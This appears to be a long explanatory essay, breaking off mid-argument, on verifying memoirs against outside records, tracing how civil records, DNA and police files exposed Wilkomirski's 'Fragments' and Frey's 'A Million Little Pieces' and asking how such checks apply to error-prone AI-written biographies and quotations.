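# Checking life stories against outside sources: the Wilkomirski and Frey memoirs and the auditing of model-written biography and history

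## What it means to check a life story from outside

There are two broad ways to test an account of someone's life: examine whether it is consistent and plausible, or compare it with records and witnesses its author did not control. Many readers found two celebrated memoirs, Binjamin Wilkomirski's *Fragments* and James Frey's *A Million Little Pieces*, consistent and plausible, but both failed when checked against outside evidence. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also produce accounts of real people and past events in seconds. The methods that exposed the two memoirs are a natural choice for auditing these accounts, but it is far from clear how well they suit the task.

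### Two memoirs

The German publisher Suhrkamp published *Fragments* in 1995. Its author, a Swiss musician, described being deported from Latvia as a toddler, surviving the Majdanek and Birkenau camps, and being secretly taken into Switzerland. Critics compared the book with the work of Primo Levi and Anne Frank, according to Penguin Random House, and it was translated into nine languages. Schocken, a Random House imprint, published an English edition in 1996. In 1999, The Village Voice reported that the book had won prizes from the Jewish Quarterly and the Jewish Book Council, and that about 50,000 copies had been printed in English. The Swiss writer Daniel Ganzfried had already reported in August 1998, based on adoption papers, that the author was born in Switzerland and had not lived the childhood he described. A historian's later investigation refuted the book completely.

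Frey's first book, *A Million Little Pieces*, came out as a memoir in 2003. It tells of a 23-year-old alcoholic and crack addict who wakes on a plane with four front teeth missing, enters a rehabilitation clinic, and is wanted by police in three states. The television host Oprah Winfrey endorsed the book, which became a bestseller. On 8 January 2006 The Smoking Gun, a three-person website that publishes police and court documents, ran a long article contradicting much of the criminal past Frey described. In *An Interview With The Smoking Gun* (Bialik, 2006), the site's editor, William Bastone, accepted that Frey had been in rehab but considered the rest "fake or wildly embellished." Frey eventually admitted to inventing many parts.

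Frey still partly defends his memoir. The University of Melbourne's *Scandal has erupted over bestselling memoir The Salt Path* reports that he called the book "85% true" in a 2025 interview, and that he has asked whether a Picasso self-portrait is invalid because it isn't photorealist. The first reply is more interesting, because in giving a percentage he concedes that a memoir contains things one can count.

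### Claims, sources and two kinds of falsehood

The unit to count is the **claim**, a single statement that can be true or false on its own, such as a date of birth or an arrest. A memoir contains thousands of claims, along with much that no record could confirm or refute, such as moods, comparisons and judgments of character.

People disagree about how much of a memoir must be factual. Alexandra Pringle, a former editor-in-chief of Bloomsbury, argued in August 2026 that a memoir verges on fiction and that readers cannot expect a factual day-by-day account. The Spectator's *Does it matter that Jason Arday’s memoir is made up?* (2026) disagrees, arguing that readers forgive reconstructed dialogue and weather but expect marathons, wars, illnesses and marriages to have happened. The accusations against Arday, who has died, remain in dispute, but the article's general argument about memoirs does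 not depend on them.

The article compares two diary accounts, by the playwright Alan Bennett and the comedian Michael Palin, of the same restaurant dinner with the actress Maggie Smith. Both say that a bit of broken glass turned up in the mixed salad, but only Bennett has Smith remark, "Very mixed." Palin's diary therefore corroborates the dinner and the glass but not the joke. His omission of the joke is weak evidence against it, since a diarist leaves out most of what people say at dinner.

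Checking Bennett's diary against Palin's is an **outside source-check**, which compares a claim with a record or witness that the account's author neither produced nor supplied. For the check to count as evidence, Palin must also be an **independent source**, meaning that his information did not come from the account being checked or from another source already counted. If Palin had based his account of the evening on Bennett's published diary, their agreement about the glass would not support Bennett's version.

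Two more terms separate the human case from the machine case. A **fabrication** is a false account that a person presents as fact, whether or not that person believes it. Belief matters here because commentators disagreed about whether Wilkomirski meant to deceive readers of *Fragments*. The television programme 60 Minutes called him a "compulsive liar", according to The Village Voice, while Philip Gourevitch, who wrote about the case for The New Yorker, thought the deception unintentional and called the book a "chronicle of a delusion." A checker can find out where Wilkomirski spent the war as a child without settling that disagreement. A **hallucination** is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, and a checker can also test it without a theory of what, if anything, the model believes.

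### What reading alone can establish

An inside check needs only the text and a reader, who may ask whether an event is plausible, whether two passages agree about a date, or whether the details are vivid enough to seem remembered. These checks are quick and easy, and looking for contradictions can give a firm result. If a narrator claims to have been in Ohio and in Paris on the same night, at least one of the claims is false, though it may take an archive to establish which. Consistency is much weaker evidence that a story is true, because a competent novelist also keeps dates straight.

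Suhrkamp checked *Fragments* before publication, after a Swiss newspaper editor wrote to warn that friends of the author considered the book fiction. Thomas Sparr, the editor in charge, consulted several Holocaust experts, who said they believed it because of its specific details. The experts were outsiders, but they had only the text and their general knowledge of the camps. Such knowledge can show that a story fits its period but not that this particular man was there, since anyone who has read the same histories can supply details that fit.

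With Frey, the same kind of reading led to the opposite verdict. Bastone told Bialik that he disbelieved the opening scene on the plane at once. He found it absurd that a gangster could have a feast trucked into a leading treatment clinic, and he doubted an episode in which the hero, having jumped bail, beats up a priest in Paris. He thought any editor should have noticed, yet editors at Doubleday read those scenes and published them. Bastone more or less blames carelessness, but the outcome of an inside check also depends heavily on who is reading, and Bastone had spent years reporting on organised crime.

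His suspicion was right, but it would have proved nothing on its own. The article was convincing because, as Bastone wrote to Frey before publishing, chunks of the book were "directly contradicted by primary sources—documents, police reports." Inside checks are therefore best used to decide where to look, and Suhrkamp's mistake was to treat them as conclusive.

### How a magazine checks a manuscript

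Some American magazines routinely check their stories against outside sources. The practice goes back to Time, whose founders set up a research department in 1923 to verify every printed word before publication, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Rise and Fall of Fact Checking*.

In *Word by Word, Line by Line*, Rolzhausen (2023) illustrates the modern procedure with the checking of "What ISIS Really Wants", Graeme Wood's 2015 article in The Atlantic. The checker first reads the piece several times and studies the subject. The author then annotates the draft with sources, or talks the checker through it, and the checker asks what the author is most worried about. The checker then underlines in red pencil every fact that needs confirming, marks legally risky passages for triple-checking, and puts a check mark through each item after confirming it.

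The checker then telephones the sources. One of Wood's main sources, an Australian named Musa Cerantonio who was known for guiding foreigners towards the Islamic State, had attributed an opinion to friends. When asked about this, he said the person was really someone he talked to in chat rooms, and the magazine changed the line. The draft also said ISIS supporters believed that leaders who failed to declare a caliphate would "remove themselves from Islam." Rolzhausen asked a preacher who supported ISIS and a Princeton scholar about this, and both found the wording too strong. Cerantonio, who had said it originally, also softened it. Checking a short article this way takes a few hours, while a long, legally risky one can take months.

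The New Yorker works similarly. In *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*, a 2002 lecture, Canby, the head of the magazine's checking department, describes taking a piece apart and putting it back together, using the writer's sources and the department's own. When the novelist John le Carré wrote that his father, a con man, ran for Parliament in 1950, a checker confirmed the year. After a long libel case over quotations ended in 1994, the magazine began to require writers' notes and tapes. Its checkers still call people, because notes can be wrong. They never read quotations back to the speakers, who tend to dislike how they sound and deny having said them. The Atlantic does go over quotations with speakers, but an objection need not stop publication.

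Less of this is outside source-checking in the strict sense than one might expect. Cerantonio was Wood's source, and the other two people Rolzhausen consulted already appeared in Wood's article. Two New Yorker checkers once spent two months on excerpts from Neil Sheehan's book about the Vietnam War, working through 25 filing cabinets in Sheehan's own house, and found nothing to correct. That is a severe test of whether a writer has reported his material accurately, but a weaker test of the material itself, because the writer collected it. The le Carré date is different because evidence of a parliamentary candidacy exists whether or not the candidate's son mentions it. Magazine checking is designed mainly to catch honest writers' mistakes, and to catch a dishonest writer it relies on items the checker can look up without the writer's help.

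### Why book publishers rely on a promise

Most books do not go through a similar check, though readers often assume they do. Publishers have historically left accuracy to authors, according to Publishers Weekly's *How Book Publishers Can Combat Misinformation* (2024). They usually rely on a warranty, a contract clause in which the author promises that the contents are true. Lawyers may also read the manuscript for passages that could lead to a libel suit.

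Recent reporting suggests little has changed. In The Bookseller's *Carelessness rife in UK publishing fact-checking*, from February 2025, an editor who had spent nearly a decade on one team estimated that they had done fact-checking on perhaps ten books. Another said that "we work on trust." Winwood's *How the publishing industry failed Jason Arday*, from September 2026, quotes an experienced non-fiction editor as saying that checking is "not a default part of the process."

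Some books are checked before publication. Cambridge and Manchester university presses send manuscripts to outside experts for peer review, and the writer Naomi Klein pays for magazine-style checking out of her own advances. But paying for checkers doesn't guarantee an accurate book. Three of them worked on Johann Hari's *Magic Pill*, which still appeared with false claims about the journalist Jay Rayner.

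Part of the explanation is money. An outside checker costs between $7,000 and $10,000 per book, or more for a long one, according to Daily Intelligencer's *Nonfiction Book Publishers Aren’t Remotely Ready for AI* (2026), and an author with a modest advance may be unable to afford it. Publishers also have less incentive to check than magazines do, because a falsehood in a magazine damages the magazine itself, while one in a book mostly damages the author. The literary agent Parris-Lamb told Columbia Journalism Review that people subscribe to The New Yorker and trust it, but few readers can name their favourite writer's publisher.

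Publishers also argue that such checking is impossible. The Spectator asks whether a historian's publisher should send teams to repeat decades of work in Chinese archives, and concludes that editors should watch for inconsistencies and apply a "smell test" rather than check medical records or contact old schoolmates. Arthur Samuelson, the editorial director of Schocken, went further about *Fragments*, saying that corroboration was not the publisher's responsibility, that Random House had relied on the German publisher, and that nobody could corroborate such a memoir anyway.

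The last point was simply mistaken, since the adoption papers existed. The historian example is fairer, but it concerns checking everything, and a publisher could check a few claims on which a book depends. Winwood once wrote in a memoir of spending a day under police suspicion after finding his father dead. His publisher never asked whether it was true, although the coroner's report was in a drawer and would have answered the question in an instant. (A document from the author's own drawer is still one that the author supplied. Getting the same report from the coroner would be better.)

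A warranty settles who is to blame if the book turns out false, but gives no evidence about whether it is. An author who sincerely believes an untrue story can sign one without hesitation and, if Gourevitch was right, Wilkomirski was in that position. When journalists questioned the truth of Raynor Winn's *The Salt Path* in 2025, Penguin pointed to a warranty and a legal read, and called both standard for most non-fiction. The Romance Studio's *Penguin Defends Due Diligence Amid 'Salt Path' Controversy* reproduces the statement. Winn called the article questioning her book highly misleading. Whoever is right about that memoir, neither safeguard involves comparing it with a record.

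### When the author is a language model

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a passage. It writes paragraphs by adding one word or piece at a time and predicting again. Further training shapes its output into answers to questions. Someone who types in the name of a scientist or a grandparent's regiment will usually get back a fluent short biography or history.

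A model can produce such an answer with or without web search. Without it, the model generates the answer from numerical values set during training and consults no documents. The reader then has only the text, and is in roughly the same position as the experts Sparr consulted. With web search, other software first finds pages and gives their text to the model, which draws on them and often adds links. This at least gives the reader somewhere to start checking.

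These accounts also reach people who never open a chatbot. The Week's *When bots write books* reports that the technology journalist Kashmir Hill found an error-riddled, AI-generated biography of herself for sale on Amazon, whose supposed author had published nine other books the same week. Conventional publishing is affected too. Steven Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT, which he called a research partner, for quotations for *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI published by Simon & Schuster. After an investigation by The New York Times (2026), he acknowledged in May 2026 that the book contained numerous made-up or misattributed quotations. One person quoted in the book told the paper that the words might pass as a description of the work in question, but "I just have never, to my knowledge, used that phrase."

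That reply shows that an inside check and an outside check gave different results for the same sentence. The quotation was plausible even to the person it was attributed to, but it was false, and one telephone call of the sort Rolzhausen makes every week was enough to find that out. In this respect the old method works unchanged on a machine's output, because a birth register or a living witness is the same whoever wrote the claim.

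Other parts of the method assume a human author. A checker at The Atlantic begins by asking the writer for sources and worries, and The New Yorker asks for notes and tapes. A model writing without search has no notes or tapes to hand over, and if asked for its sources, it generates more text that also needs checking. A warranty from it would guarantee nothing. A model can also write a different version of a life story for each person who asks, while checking one article by Rolzhausen's procedure can take months.

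## The Wilkomirski case: civil records against a remembered childhood

In February 1995, before Suhrkamp published *Fragments*, Hanno Helbling sent the publisher a warning that was specific enough to check. Helbling was a former head of the arts pages at the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, a leading Swiss daily. According to Peeters (2018), in *Traumatisme ou mensonge ?*, he pointed to inconsistencies in the story, especially about the author's age, and wrote that the man calling himself Binjamin Wilkomirski was really named Bruno Dössekker. According to Shibasaki (2011), in *The Wilkomirski Affair Reexamined*, Helbling could have accepted the book as a novel but thought it dangerous to present it as a real memoir.

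### What Suhrkamp asked for and what it got

According to Maliszewski, in *A Holocaust Fantasy*, production stopped while the agent and the publisher investigated. Suhrkamp asked the author for documents to support his account of his origins, such as a birth certificate and naturalisation papers. Shibasaki mentions only letters vouching for him from his therapist, Monika Matta, and a friend, the psychologist Elitsur Bernstein. But Peeters says that he also supplied an extract from a birth certificate, and said that someone had deliberately falsified his identity when he was adopted.

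Suhrkamp knew Wilkomirski's official date of birth, 12 February 1941, by the time the book came out, because he gives it in the afterword. Richmond (2002), in *The victim of his own imagination*, says that the publisher added this afterword following its inquiries. Wilkomirski dismisses the document recording this date as "a makeshift summary, no actual birth certificate" and says he has taken legal steps to annul his official identity.

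That date conflicted with the book's opening, set in Riga in 1941, when the narrator is about three and watches Latvian militiamen kill a man who may be his father. A boy born in February 1941 would have been a baby. Either the document belonged to somebody else or the opening scene could not be a memory. The obvious place to check first was the registry in Biel, the Swiss town the document listed as the place of birth.

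Suhrkamp turned to an expert instead. The Village Voice reports that Thomas Sparr consulted several, but Sparr says in Lappin's *The Boy Who Had Two Lives* (1999) that he and his colleagues approached one other person for her historical authority. That person was Lea Balint, who ran an Israeli bureau for people who had lost their identities as children in the war. She had no doubt that Wilkomirski had lived in a Jewish orphanage in Cracow, because he remembered people and details he could not otherwise have known.

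But he could have known them by other means. Wilkomirski had read about the period for years, had repeatedly visited Poland with an interpreter, and owned some 2,000 books on the Holocaust. The two letters were no better as evidence of where he had been in 1943. Bernstein met him in 1979 and Matta treated him in the early 1990s, so they could describe his distress but had only his word for its cause.

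Suhrkamp's decision had some basis. Many Jewish children survived under false names, and official papers about them are often missing or unreliable. A publisher who rejected every memoir that conflicted with a birth certificate would reject some true ones. But Suhrkamp accepted a reason for distrusting the birth certificate without investigating it.

### Ganzfried follows the papers

The exposure began as a magazine profile. The Swiss magazine Passages asked Daniel Ganzfried to write about Wilkomirski, a clarinet maker who had become an author, for an issue about people with creative talents outside their day jobs. Ganzfried was the son of an Auschwitz survivor and had published a novel about the Holocaust. He interviewed Wilkomirski, found his account hard to believe and went looking for documents. Passages turned down the finished article, complaining that it had wanted a sophisticated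 portrait, "not a character assassination." The weekly Weltwoche, which had helped pay for the research, published it in August 1998 and followed it with a second piece in September.

The documents concerned a boy named Bruno Grosjean. Ganzfried found the earliest and latest of the records below. Lappin later obtained exact dates for the children's home and the move to Zurich, and the historian Stefan Maechler then identified the foster families.

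| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 February 1941 | Yvonne Grosjean, who is unmarried, gives birth to Bruno in Biel |
| 1 February 1943 | Bruno goes to his first foster family |
| December 1943 | He moves to a second family |
| 11 June 1944 | He moves to a third, in a farmhouse |
| March 1945 | He enters Sonnhalde, a children's home in the mountain resort of Adelboden |
| 13 October 1945 | Kurt and Martha Dössekker, a wealthy and childless couple in Zurich, take him in |
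| 1947 | He starts school in Zurich |
| 4 October 1957 | The Dössekkers adopt him |

The sources disagree about when the boy arrived. The archivist in Adelboden gave Lappin the date 20 March 1945, while Shibasaki, following Maechler, gives 8 March. The difference does not affect the comparison with *Fragments*, since both dates put Bruno in the Swiss Alps when the book's narrator is in Poland.

Walter Stauffer, a care worker in Biel, seems to have been Bruno's guardian from the boy's birth until 1957, when Stauffer signed the adoption papers. Bruno's father contributed to the cost of his care over the same period. Such obligations leave records because somebody has to account for the money and the signatures, and the officials who kept those records in the 1940s had no reason to expect that anyone would compare them with a memoir.

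Wilkomirski was partly right about his birth document. The Biel registry did not issue it when he was born, it is headed "summarised birth certificate," and it omits the father's name. But Lappin thought it hardly looked makeshift. It names the mother and the adoptive parents, gives the place and time of birth, and bears the registrar's stamp and signature.

Ganzfried also found people to ask, including Yvonne Grosjean's brother Max, who was still alive. Wilkomirski said he was circumcised, but his former wife and a former girlfriend both told Ganzfried he was not. Their answers prove little about his origins, but they bear on how far to trust him about things he was in a position to know. According to Peeters, Wilkomirski had an explanation for this too, saying that many Jews had stopped circumcising their sons after 1938.

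Readers of Weltwoche could not yet inspect the evidence themselves, so they had to decide whether to believe Ganzfried or Wilkomirski. Ganzfried did not release copies of the adoption papers. He told The Village Voice that they were confidential and that only Wilkomirski could make them public. As far as Ganzfried knew, neither the agent nor the German publisher had asked Wilkomirski to do so.

### The other child

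Wilkomirski said the papers belonged to someone else, not that they were forged. He said the Dössekkers had first taken in the real Bruno Grosjean, who left, and had then given Bruno's name and papers to him, a Jewish boy who perhaps had none of his own. He remembered finding a room full of old toys in their house, which was soon empty after he mentioned it to his adoptive mother. He also remembered meeting a teenager, called "Rolf or something like that", who was glad to have escaped being raised by the Dössekkers and was about to emigrate to the United States. He told Lappin he had no evidence for the exchange "except for my memories."

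Swiss history made this more believable. From the 1920s to the 1970s, a Swiss welfare organisation campaigned to remove Gypsy children from the streets, and some of those children lost both their parents and their names. Wilkomirski cited them to show what the Swiss state was capable of.

His explanation was hard to test because it accounted for every document Ganzfried had found. If a couple gives one child's papers to another, the birth entry, the guardian's files and the adoption order look the same as if there had been only one child. Ganzfried still lacked **identity matching**, which means establishing that a record and an account concern the same person, and more documents about Bruno Grosjean would not have provided it.

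But the two versions differ in other ways. If there were two boys, Wilkomirski should have no biological relationship to the Grosjeans and no memories of the places where Bruno lived before the Dössekkers took him in. Somebody should have noticed the exchange, above all Stauffer, who had been responsible for Bruno since his birth. (Stauffer died soon after signing the adoption papers, so nobody could ask him.) And a second man, born in Biel in February 1941, should have lived on somewhere, but the only candidate Wilkomirski could offer was Rolf.

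Some of Wilkomirski's conduct fitted his explanation badly. When Yvonne Grosjean died in 1981, he accepted an inheritance from her, and he later said he had needed the money because he earned little as a musician. That motive is understandable, but it is odd to accept an inheritance from a stranger while trying to shed her son's identity. He also wrote to a man he hoped was his father that 12 February was his official birthday because it was the anniversary of his arrival in Switzerland. If he was using Bruno's papers, 12 February was his official birthday simply because it was Bruno's.

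One small piece of evidence supported Wilkomirski. In the late summer of 1998 he visited Max Grosjean and looked at photographs of Yvonne and the baby. Nobody in the room saw a resemblance, though comparing a man in his fifties with a picture of an infant is a weak test.

### Why Lappin believed him and then did not

Lappin was editing the Jewish Quarterly when it gave *Fragments* its prize, and she felt sympathy for the author whether or not his book was true. She had read Ganzfried's articles before she visited him at his farmhouse. They talked from ten in the morning until almost six. He trembled and wept when he described the camps, and his partner, Verena, said he still moved his feet in his sleep to keep the rats away. Lappin left convinced that no one could fabricate such suffering to justify a book.

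However, anguish can be real without its supposed cause being real. Verena also believed him because his stories were always consistent, but by then he had been working on them for years.

Lappin then made the enquiries that Suhrkamp could have made. Wilkomirski told her it would be better not to disturb his supposed uncle, Max Grosjean, which she took as a reason to contact him. Max and his wife were happy to talk. They said that in 1940 a car had knocked Yvonne off her bicycle, and in hospital she learned that she was pregnant. Max had wanted to adopt the boy and sent his fiancée to Adelboden to see him. The staff showed her Bruno but told her it was too late, because a doctor's family was going to foster him. Kurt Dössekker was a doctor. Yvonne visited her son in Adelboden at least once, but the authorities did not allow her to know where he would go next.

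The couple's recollections agree with the files about the home and what happened to the boy afterwards, and add details that files would not include. But the couple could not identify the author, because neither had seen Bruno again after Adelboden.

The evidence for Wilkomirski's account weakened as Lappin investigated. She telephoned several people who had lived in the Cracow orphanage, and none remembered a boy like him. A carer he names in the book had met him in 1994 and not recognised him. The book also describes a girl called Mila as a fellow survivor of the camps. But in July 1994, before publication, Wilkomirski had conceded in a fax to a friend that, according to Red Cross records, she had spent the war in hiding.

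Lappin explains her change of mind by listing the birth certificate, the adoption records, Wilkomirski's continual revisions of his story, the fact that no one in Cracow remembered him, and his refusal to take a DNA test. She already knew of the main documents when she believed him, but she seems to have since gained a reason to prefer them to his explanation. His tears would have looked the same whether he had survived Majdanek or had only come to believe that he had. But the archivist in Adelboden might have found no record of Bruno Grosjean, and Max might have told a story that conflicted with the files.

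### What historians could tell from the text

Historians had also been finding mistakes in the book. Raul Hilberg, a leading historian of the Holocaust, read it in German and English when the German weekly Die Zeit asked for an assessment. Peeters quotes Hilberg, who thought the partisan bands and German tanks in the Polish scenes were plainly invented. He also objected that the German woman who finds the boy at a farm wears a uniform that female guards wore only inside the camps, and that she says "Majdanek" when the Germans always called that camp Lublin. According to Shibasaki, Lawrence Langer, a specialist in Holocaust literature, had recognised the book as fiction when he read it, though he admired the author's powers of description.

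Hilberg's objections are better than a general impression of authenticity because each is a specific claim about tanks or uniforms that another historian could dispute. But they do not show that the author was never in a camp, since a survivor who was a small child at the time might well get such details wrong.

Shibasaki describes a case that Langer investigated. For almost twenty years, a woman told schools and synagogues that she had spent four and a half years in Auschwitz and had repeatedly entered a gas chamber where the Germans turned on water instead of gas. According to records, a woman of her name arrived at the Theresienstadt ghetto from Vienna in June 1943, left for Auschwitz on 10 October 1944, and reached a different camp on 12 October. She had been in Auschwitz for two days. The Nazis had deported her, but her story was mostly wrong. Hilberg would presumably have objected to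 a transcript of her talks as well, so distinguishing her from Wilkomirski requires evidence of where each of them was.

### Maechler's access to the files

In April 1999 Wilkomirski's literary agent, Eva Koralnik, commissioned Maechler to investigate the memoir. Maechler was a Swiss historian who had studied antisemitism and Switzerland's treatment of refugees. The Village Voice doubted that an investigator could be objective when the person paying him had a financial stake in the answer. Ganzfried was more hopeful, provided that Maechler got full access, including to the publishers' and agent's files. Koralnik also had a reason to want the truth. She had represented many Jewish authors, and Maliszewski suggests that establishing the facts, even late, would help protect her reputation.

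Wilkomirski, his family and his friends cooperated with Maechler. According to Penguin Random House's *The Wilkomirski Affair*, Maechler consulted hundreds of government and personal documents and interviewed witnesses and relatives in seven countries. He concluded that Ganzfried was right, although a different conclusion would have suited his client commercially.

Maechler's most useful addition concerned the years before Adelboden, about which Lappin had found out almost nothing. Gross and Hoffman (2004) summarise his findings in *Memory, Authority, and Identity*. The mother struggled to bring up the child alone under an unsympathetic official guardian, and the boy entered foster care at about two. The guardian's files describe him as increasingly difficult to manage. The third placement went especially badly. The foster mother was mentally unstable and smashed things in fits of rage. Her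 son René, who was 18 during the placement, told Maechler that the little boy used to crawl into a corner in terror.

René also recognised parts of *Fragments*. Shibasaki reports that the Polish farm in the book, with its stable and barn, reminded René strongly of his family's home. The powerful farmer's wife, who can be cruel and who at one point sits weeping in the middle of the room with her clothes torn, seemed to him an exact portrait of his mother. He thought he was probably the model for the narrator's eldest brother, and found that the book even correctly described how light fell into the cellar.

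René's account calls for some caution because he was looking for resemblances in a finished book more than fifty years later, and angry farmers' wives are not rare in literature. The cellar is harder to explain as coincidence. If René was right, the story about exchanged papers is hard to sustain, because a boy who came from Poland and took over Bruno's name in Zurich would have had no memories of Bruno's third foster home.

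### The DNA test

A biological test could settle the matter much more directly. Max Grosjean was reportedly willing to give blood, but Wilkomirski refused, even after Koralnik begged him. "What would it prove?" he asked The New Yorker. He did not object to such tests in general, since he had already taken one with Yaakov Maroco, the man he hoped was his father. That test ruled out the relationship. Philip Gourevitch told The Village Voice that the documents already appeared watertight, and that the only reason to doubt that the author was Bruno Grosjean was that he denied it.

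The Zurich prosecutors, who were investigating a criminal complaint about the book, eventually ordered a test. Peeters dates it to 2001 and Shibasaki to 2002. Richmond's account, the closest to the event, was published on 27 April 2002 and mentions that the Neue Zürcher Zeitung had just reported the result of tests "recently carried out." The result was therefore public by then, though the laboratory work may have begun earlier.

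The sources agree that the comparison identified Wilkomirski as Bruno Grosjean. Shibasaki says Wilkomirski was compared with Bruno's father, while Peeters says it was with another of the father's children. Either way, the Grosjean side was not needed after all. The father had helped pay for Bruno's care, so a match connected the adult author to the child in the files. An exchange of papers could explain certificates in the wrong name, but not a blood relationship to that man. According to Peeters, Wilkomirski continued to deny that he was Bruno.

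### Did he believe it?

People still disagreed after the DNA test about whether Wilkomirski meant to deceive anyone. Ganzfried took him for a con man. Richmond, who had been one of the judges for the Jewish Quarterly prize, thinks Wilkomirski knew what he was doing but had more complicated motives than money. Maliszewski considers him a man who successfully deceived himself, and Gross and Hoffman also conclude that he believes his story. As they describe Maechler's reading, Wilkomirski kept the emotions of a frightening early childhood but replaced its events, which he could hardly have remembered, with events from the history of the Holocaust.

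Some evidence suggests that Wilkomirski was sincere. According to Shibasaki, he began telling people he was Jewish in the mid-1960s, about thirty years before he had a book to sell. In 1980 Bernstein heard him speak Yiddish while delirious after an operation, which shows that he had learned some Yiddish, but not where he learned it. Psychologists have also shown that people can acquire false memories. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell, published in 1995, 24 people read descriptions of three real events from their childhoods and an invented one, about getting lost in a shopping centre at around the age of five. Six of them accepted the invented event and added details of their own. Getting lost in a shopping centre is very different from spending a childhood in Majdanek, so the experiment makes it more believable that Wilkomirski deceived himself but doesn't show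 that he did.

Other facts look more like deceit. He published the chapter about Mila after learning that the Red Cross records contradicted it, and after Ganzfried's articles he told an interviewer that readers had always been free to take the book as fiction or as fact. But most of his behaviour could fit either deceit or sincere belief. He may have refused a DNA test because he expected to fail it, or because he believed his story and could not bear to risk losing the only past he had.

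The records would be identical either way, so they cannot be used to distinguish between the two, as the legal proceedings illustrate. In October 1999 a Zurich lawyer filed a complaint calling the book "a cold-blooded swindle" and protesting that he would never have bought it as a novel. The prosecutor's inquiry produced the DNA result, which ended any reasonable doubt about who the author was, but in December 2002 the prosecutor announced that she had found no evidence of criminal fraud.

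### What the publishers did

The publishers kept the book on sale for more than a year after the Weltwoche article. They were still standing by Wilkomirski's memories when the Jewish news agency JTA covered the first doubts. Carol Brown Janeway, who had bought the English rights and translated the book, gave The New Yorker a humane reason for this. She asked where the publishers would be if they abandoned him, he harmed himself, and the accusations then proved false. That is a good reason to treat an author carefully during an investigation, but not to postpone it. Ganzfried complained to The Village Voice that Arthur Samuelson of Schocken could have taken the lead by asking Wilkomirski to release his papers.

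Maechler's draft changed the publishers' minds. Suhrkamp withdrew the hardback in October 1999 after seeing the draft, according to JTA's *Discredited Holocaust memoir to keep its Jewish book award*. Schocken suspended publication on 1 November, according to an NYU note on the book. Its parent company stopped reprints, advertising and promotion, calling the new evidence "sufficiently conclusive to require action" in a statement quoted by Publishers Weekly. By then the American edition had sold about 35,000 copies. In 2001 Schocken reissued the text as an appendix to Maechler's report.

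The prize-givers were divided over whether to withdraw their awards. The city of Zurich withdrew its 1995 award but did not ask for its 6,000 francs back, according to Swissinfo's *Zurich withdraws literary award*. The Jewish Quarterly revoked its prize in the spring of 2000. The president of the Jewish Book Council thought withdrawing the American award after several years would achieve nothing.

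### Misha Defonseca

A later case shows that this can be much quicker when the author concedes. In 1997 Misha Defonseca, a Belgian living in Massachusetts, published a memoir about being a Jewish girl who walked across wartime Europe, accompanied by wolves, in search of her deported parents. Critics found it implausible from the start, but as Shibasaki notes, nobody had decisive proof that it was invented. A French edition became a bestseller and was made into a film.

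The proof came in February 2008 from parish and school records. A team led by the genealogists Sharon Sergeant and Colleen Fitzpatrick worked out that Defonseca was Monique de Wael, whose family was not Jewish. Jane Daniel, the book's American publisher, posted a baptismal certificate from a Brussels church and the register of a primary school near the de Waels' home. The register showed Monique enrolling in September 1943, two years after Misha had supposedly left the city. Daniel had a motive to discredit Defonseca, because a court had ordered her to pay Defonseca and the book's ghostwriter $22.5 million, but this did not weaken the evidence, since she had created neither document.

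The school register contradicts the memoir only if Misha and Monique are the same person. Wilkomirski refused to concede the equivalent point about himself even after the DNA test, but Defonseca conceded it on 29 February 2008. She said the book was "not the true reality, but it is my reality." The Germans had arrested her parents, who were members of the Belgian resistance, when she was four and later killed them.

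## The Frey case: police and court files against a claimed criminal past

Wilkomirski denied being the boy in the Swiss files, so investigators had to establish who he was before they could use the files to refute him. James Frey never disputed his name, parents or home town. His fabrications mostly concerned a criminal career, which is risky to invent because an arrest in the United States normally leaves records with a police force, a court and perhaps a jail. The three journalists who ran The Smoking Gun spent six weeks looking for Frey's records.

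### A request for a mugshot

The Smoking Gun's staff began by looking for a mugshot of James Frey and had not set out to test his memoir. On 21 November 2005, a reader had emailed suggesting Frey for the site's collection of celebrity mugshots. In *William Bastone on James Frey and The Smoking Gun*, the site's editor told Keefer (2006) that if they had found the picture straight away, they would simply have posted it.

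The managing editor, Andrew Goldberg, looked up Frey's date of birth and addresses and ran computer checks for a few days. He found nothing, and Bastone told him to drop it. After Thanksgiving, Bastone bought *A Million Little Pieces* and its sequel, *My Friend Leonard*, which follows Frey after he leaves the clinic. In the books, police arrest Frey 13 or 14 times, which made the failed search look odd. But the books were little help in finding the arrests because, Bastone told Bialik, they gave almost no sense of time and mentioned Ohio, Michigan and North Carolina without naming a county or a jail.

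The Smoking Gun's journalists decided to test only events that should have left records at a courthouse, a police department or a motor vehicle agency. According to their article, *A Million Little Lies* (2006), they had little choice because nearly every character who could have confirmed the rest had, in Frey's telling, died, vanished, been institutionalized or gone to prison for life. Of the 14 arrests Frey claimed, nine would have happened when he was a minor, which left five that should have produced a booking photograph and a file.

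### The arrest in Ohio

The most important of these was in Ohio. In the book, Frey is drunk and high on crack when he drives onto a pavement and hits a policeman at about five miles an hour. He fights the officers who arrive as backup and urges the crowd to free him. Much of the later suspense at the clinic comes from the prison sentence he expects.

Frey had studied at Denison University in Granville, a village in Licking County, so the journalists guessed that he was arrested in that county. The county's felony court and Granville's own small court had no record of him, and the county's municipal court had a traffic ticket from 1990. Sheriff Randy Thorp found no sign that Frey had ever been an inmate of the county jail. Robert Becker, the chief prosecutor since 1984, searched his office's computer and an older card index and found no case. He also read the relevant pages of the book and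 pointed out that Ohio had no felony drunk-driving charge until after 1996, and no crime called "felony mayhem" at all.

The Granville police also found nothing at first. Then Sergeant Dave Dudgeon went through some old binders of mugshots and found one of Frey, taken in the early hours of 25 October 1992. The incident report, which listed Dudgeon himself as the arresting officer, was in the basement. The department had plenty of storage space and had never needed to throw away its old files.

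| Frey's book | Police report |
|---|---|
| He hits a policeman with his car | His front tyre rolls onto the kerb, just missing a power pole |
| He swings at officers, who beat him with clubs | He "was polite and cooperative at all times" |
| A test puts his blood alcohol at .29 | He declines to take a test |
| He has a bag of crack | He has a half-full bottle of beer |
| He faces ten charges, several of them felonies | He faces three: drunk driving, driving without a licence and having an open container |
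| He spends the night in jail | He leaves on a $733 bond within five hours |

Police who had beaten a drunken graduate might well have left that out of their report, but they would have had good reason to include his attack on them, since it would have justified the beating. Dudgeon also told the journalists that he thought he would remember being hit by a car, and that none had hit him in 17 years on the force.

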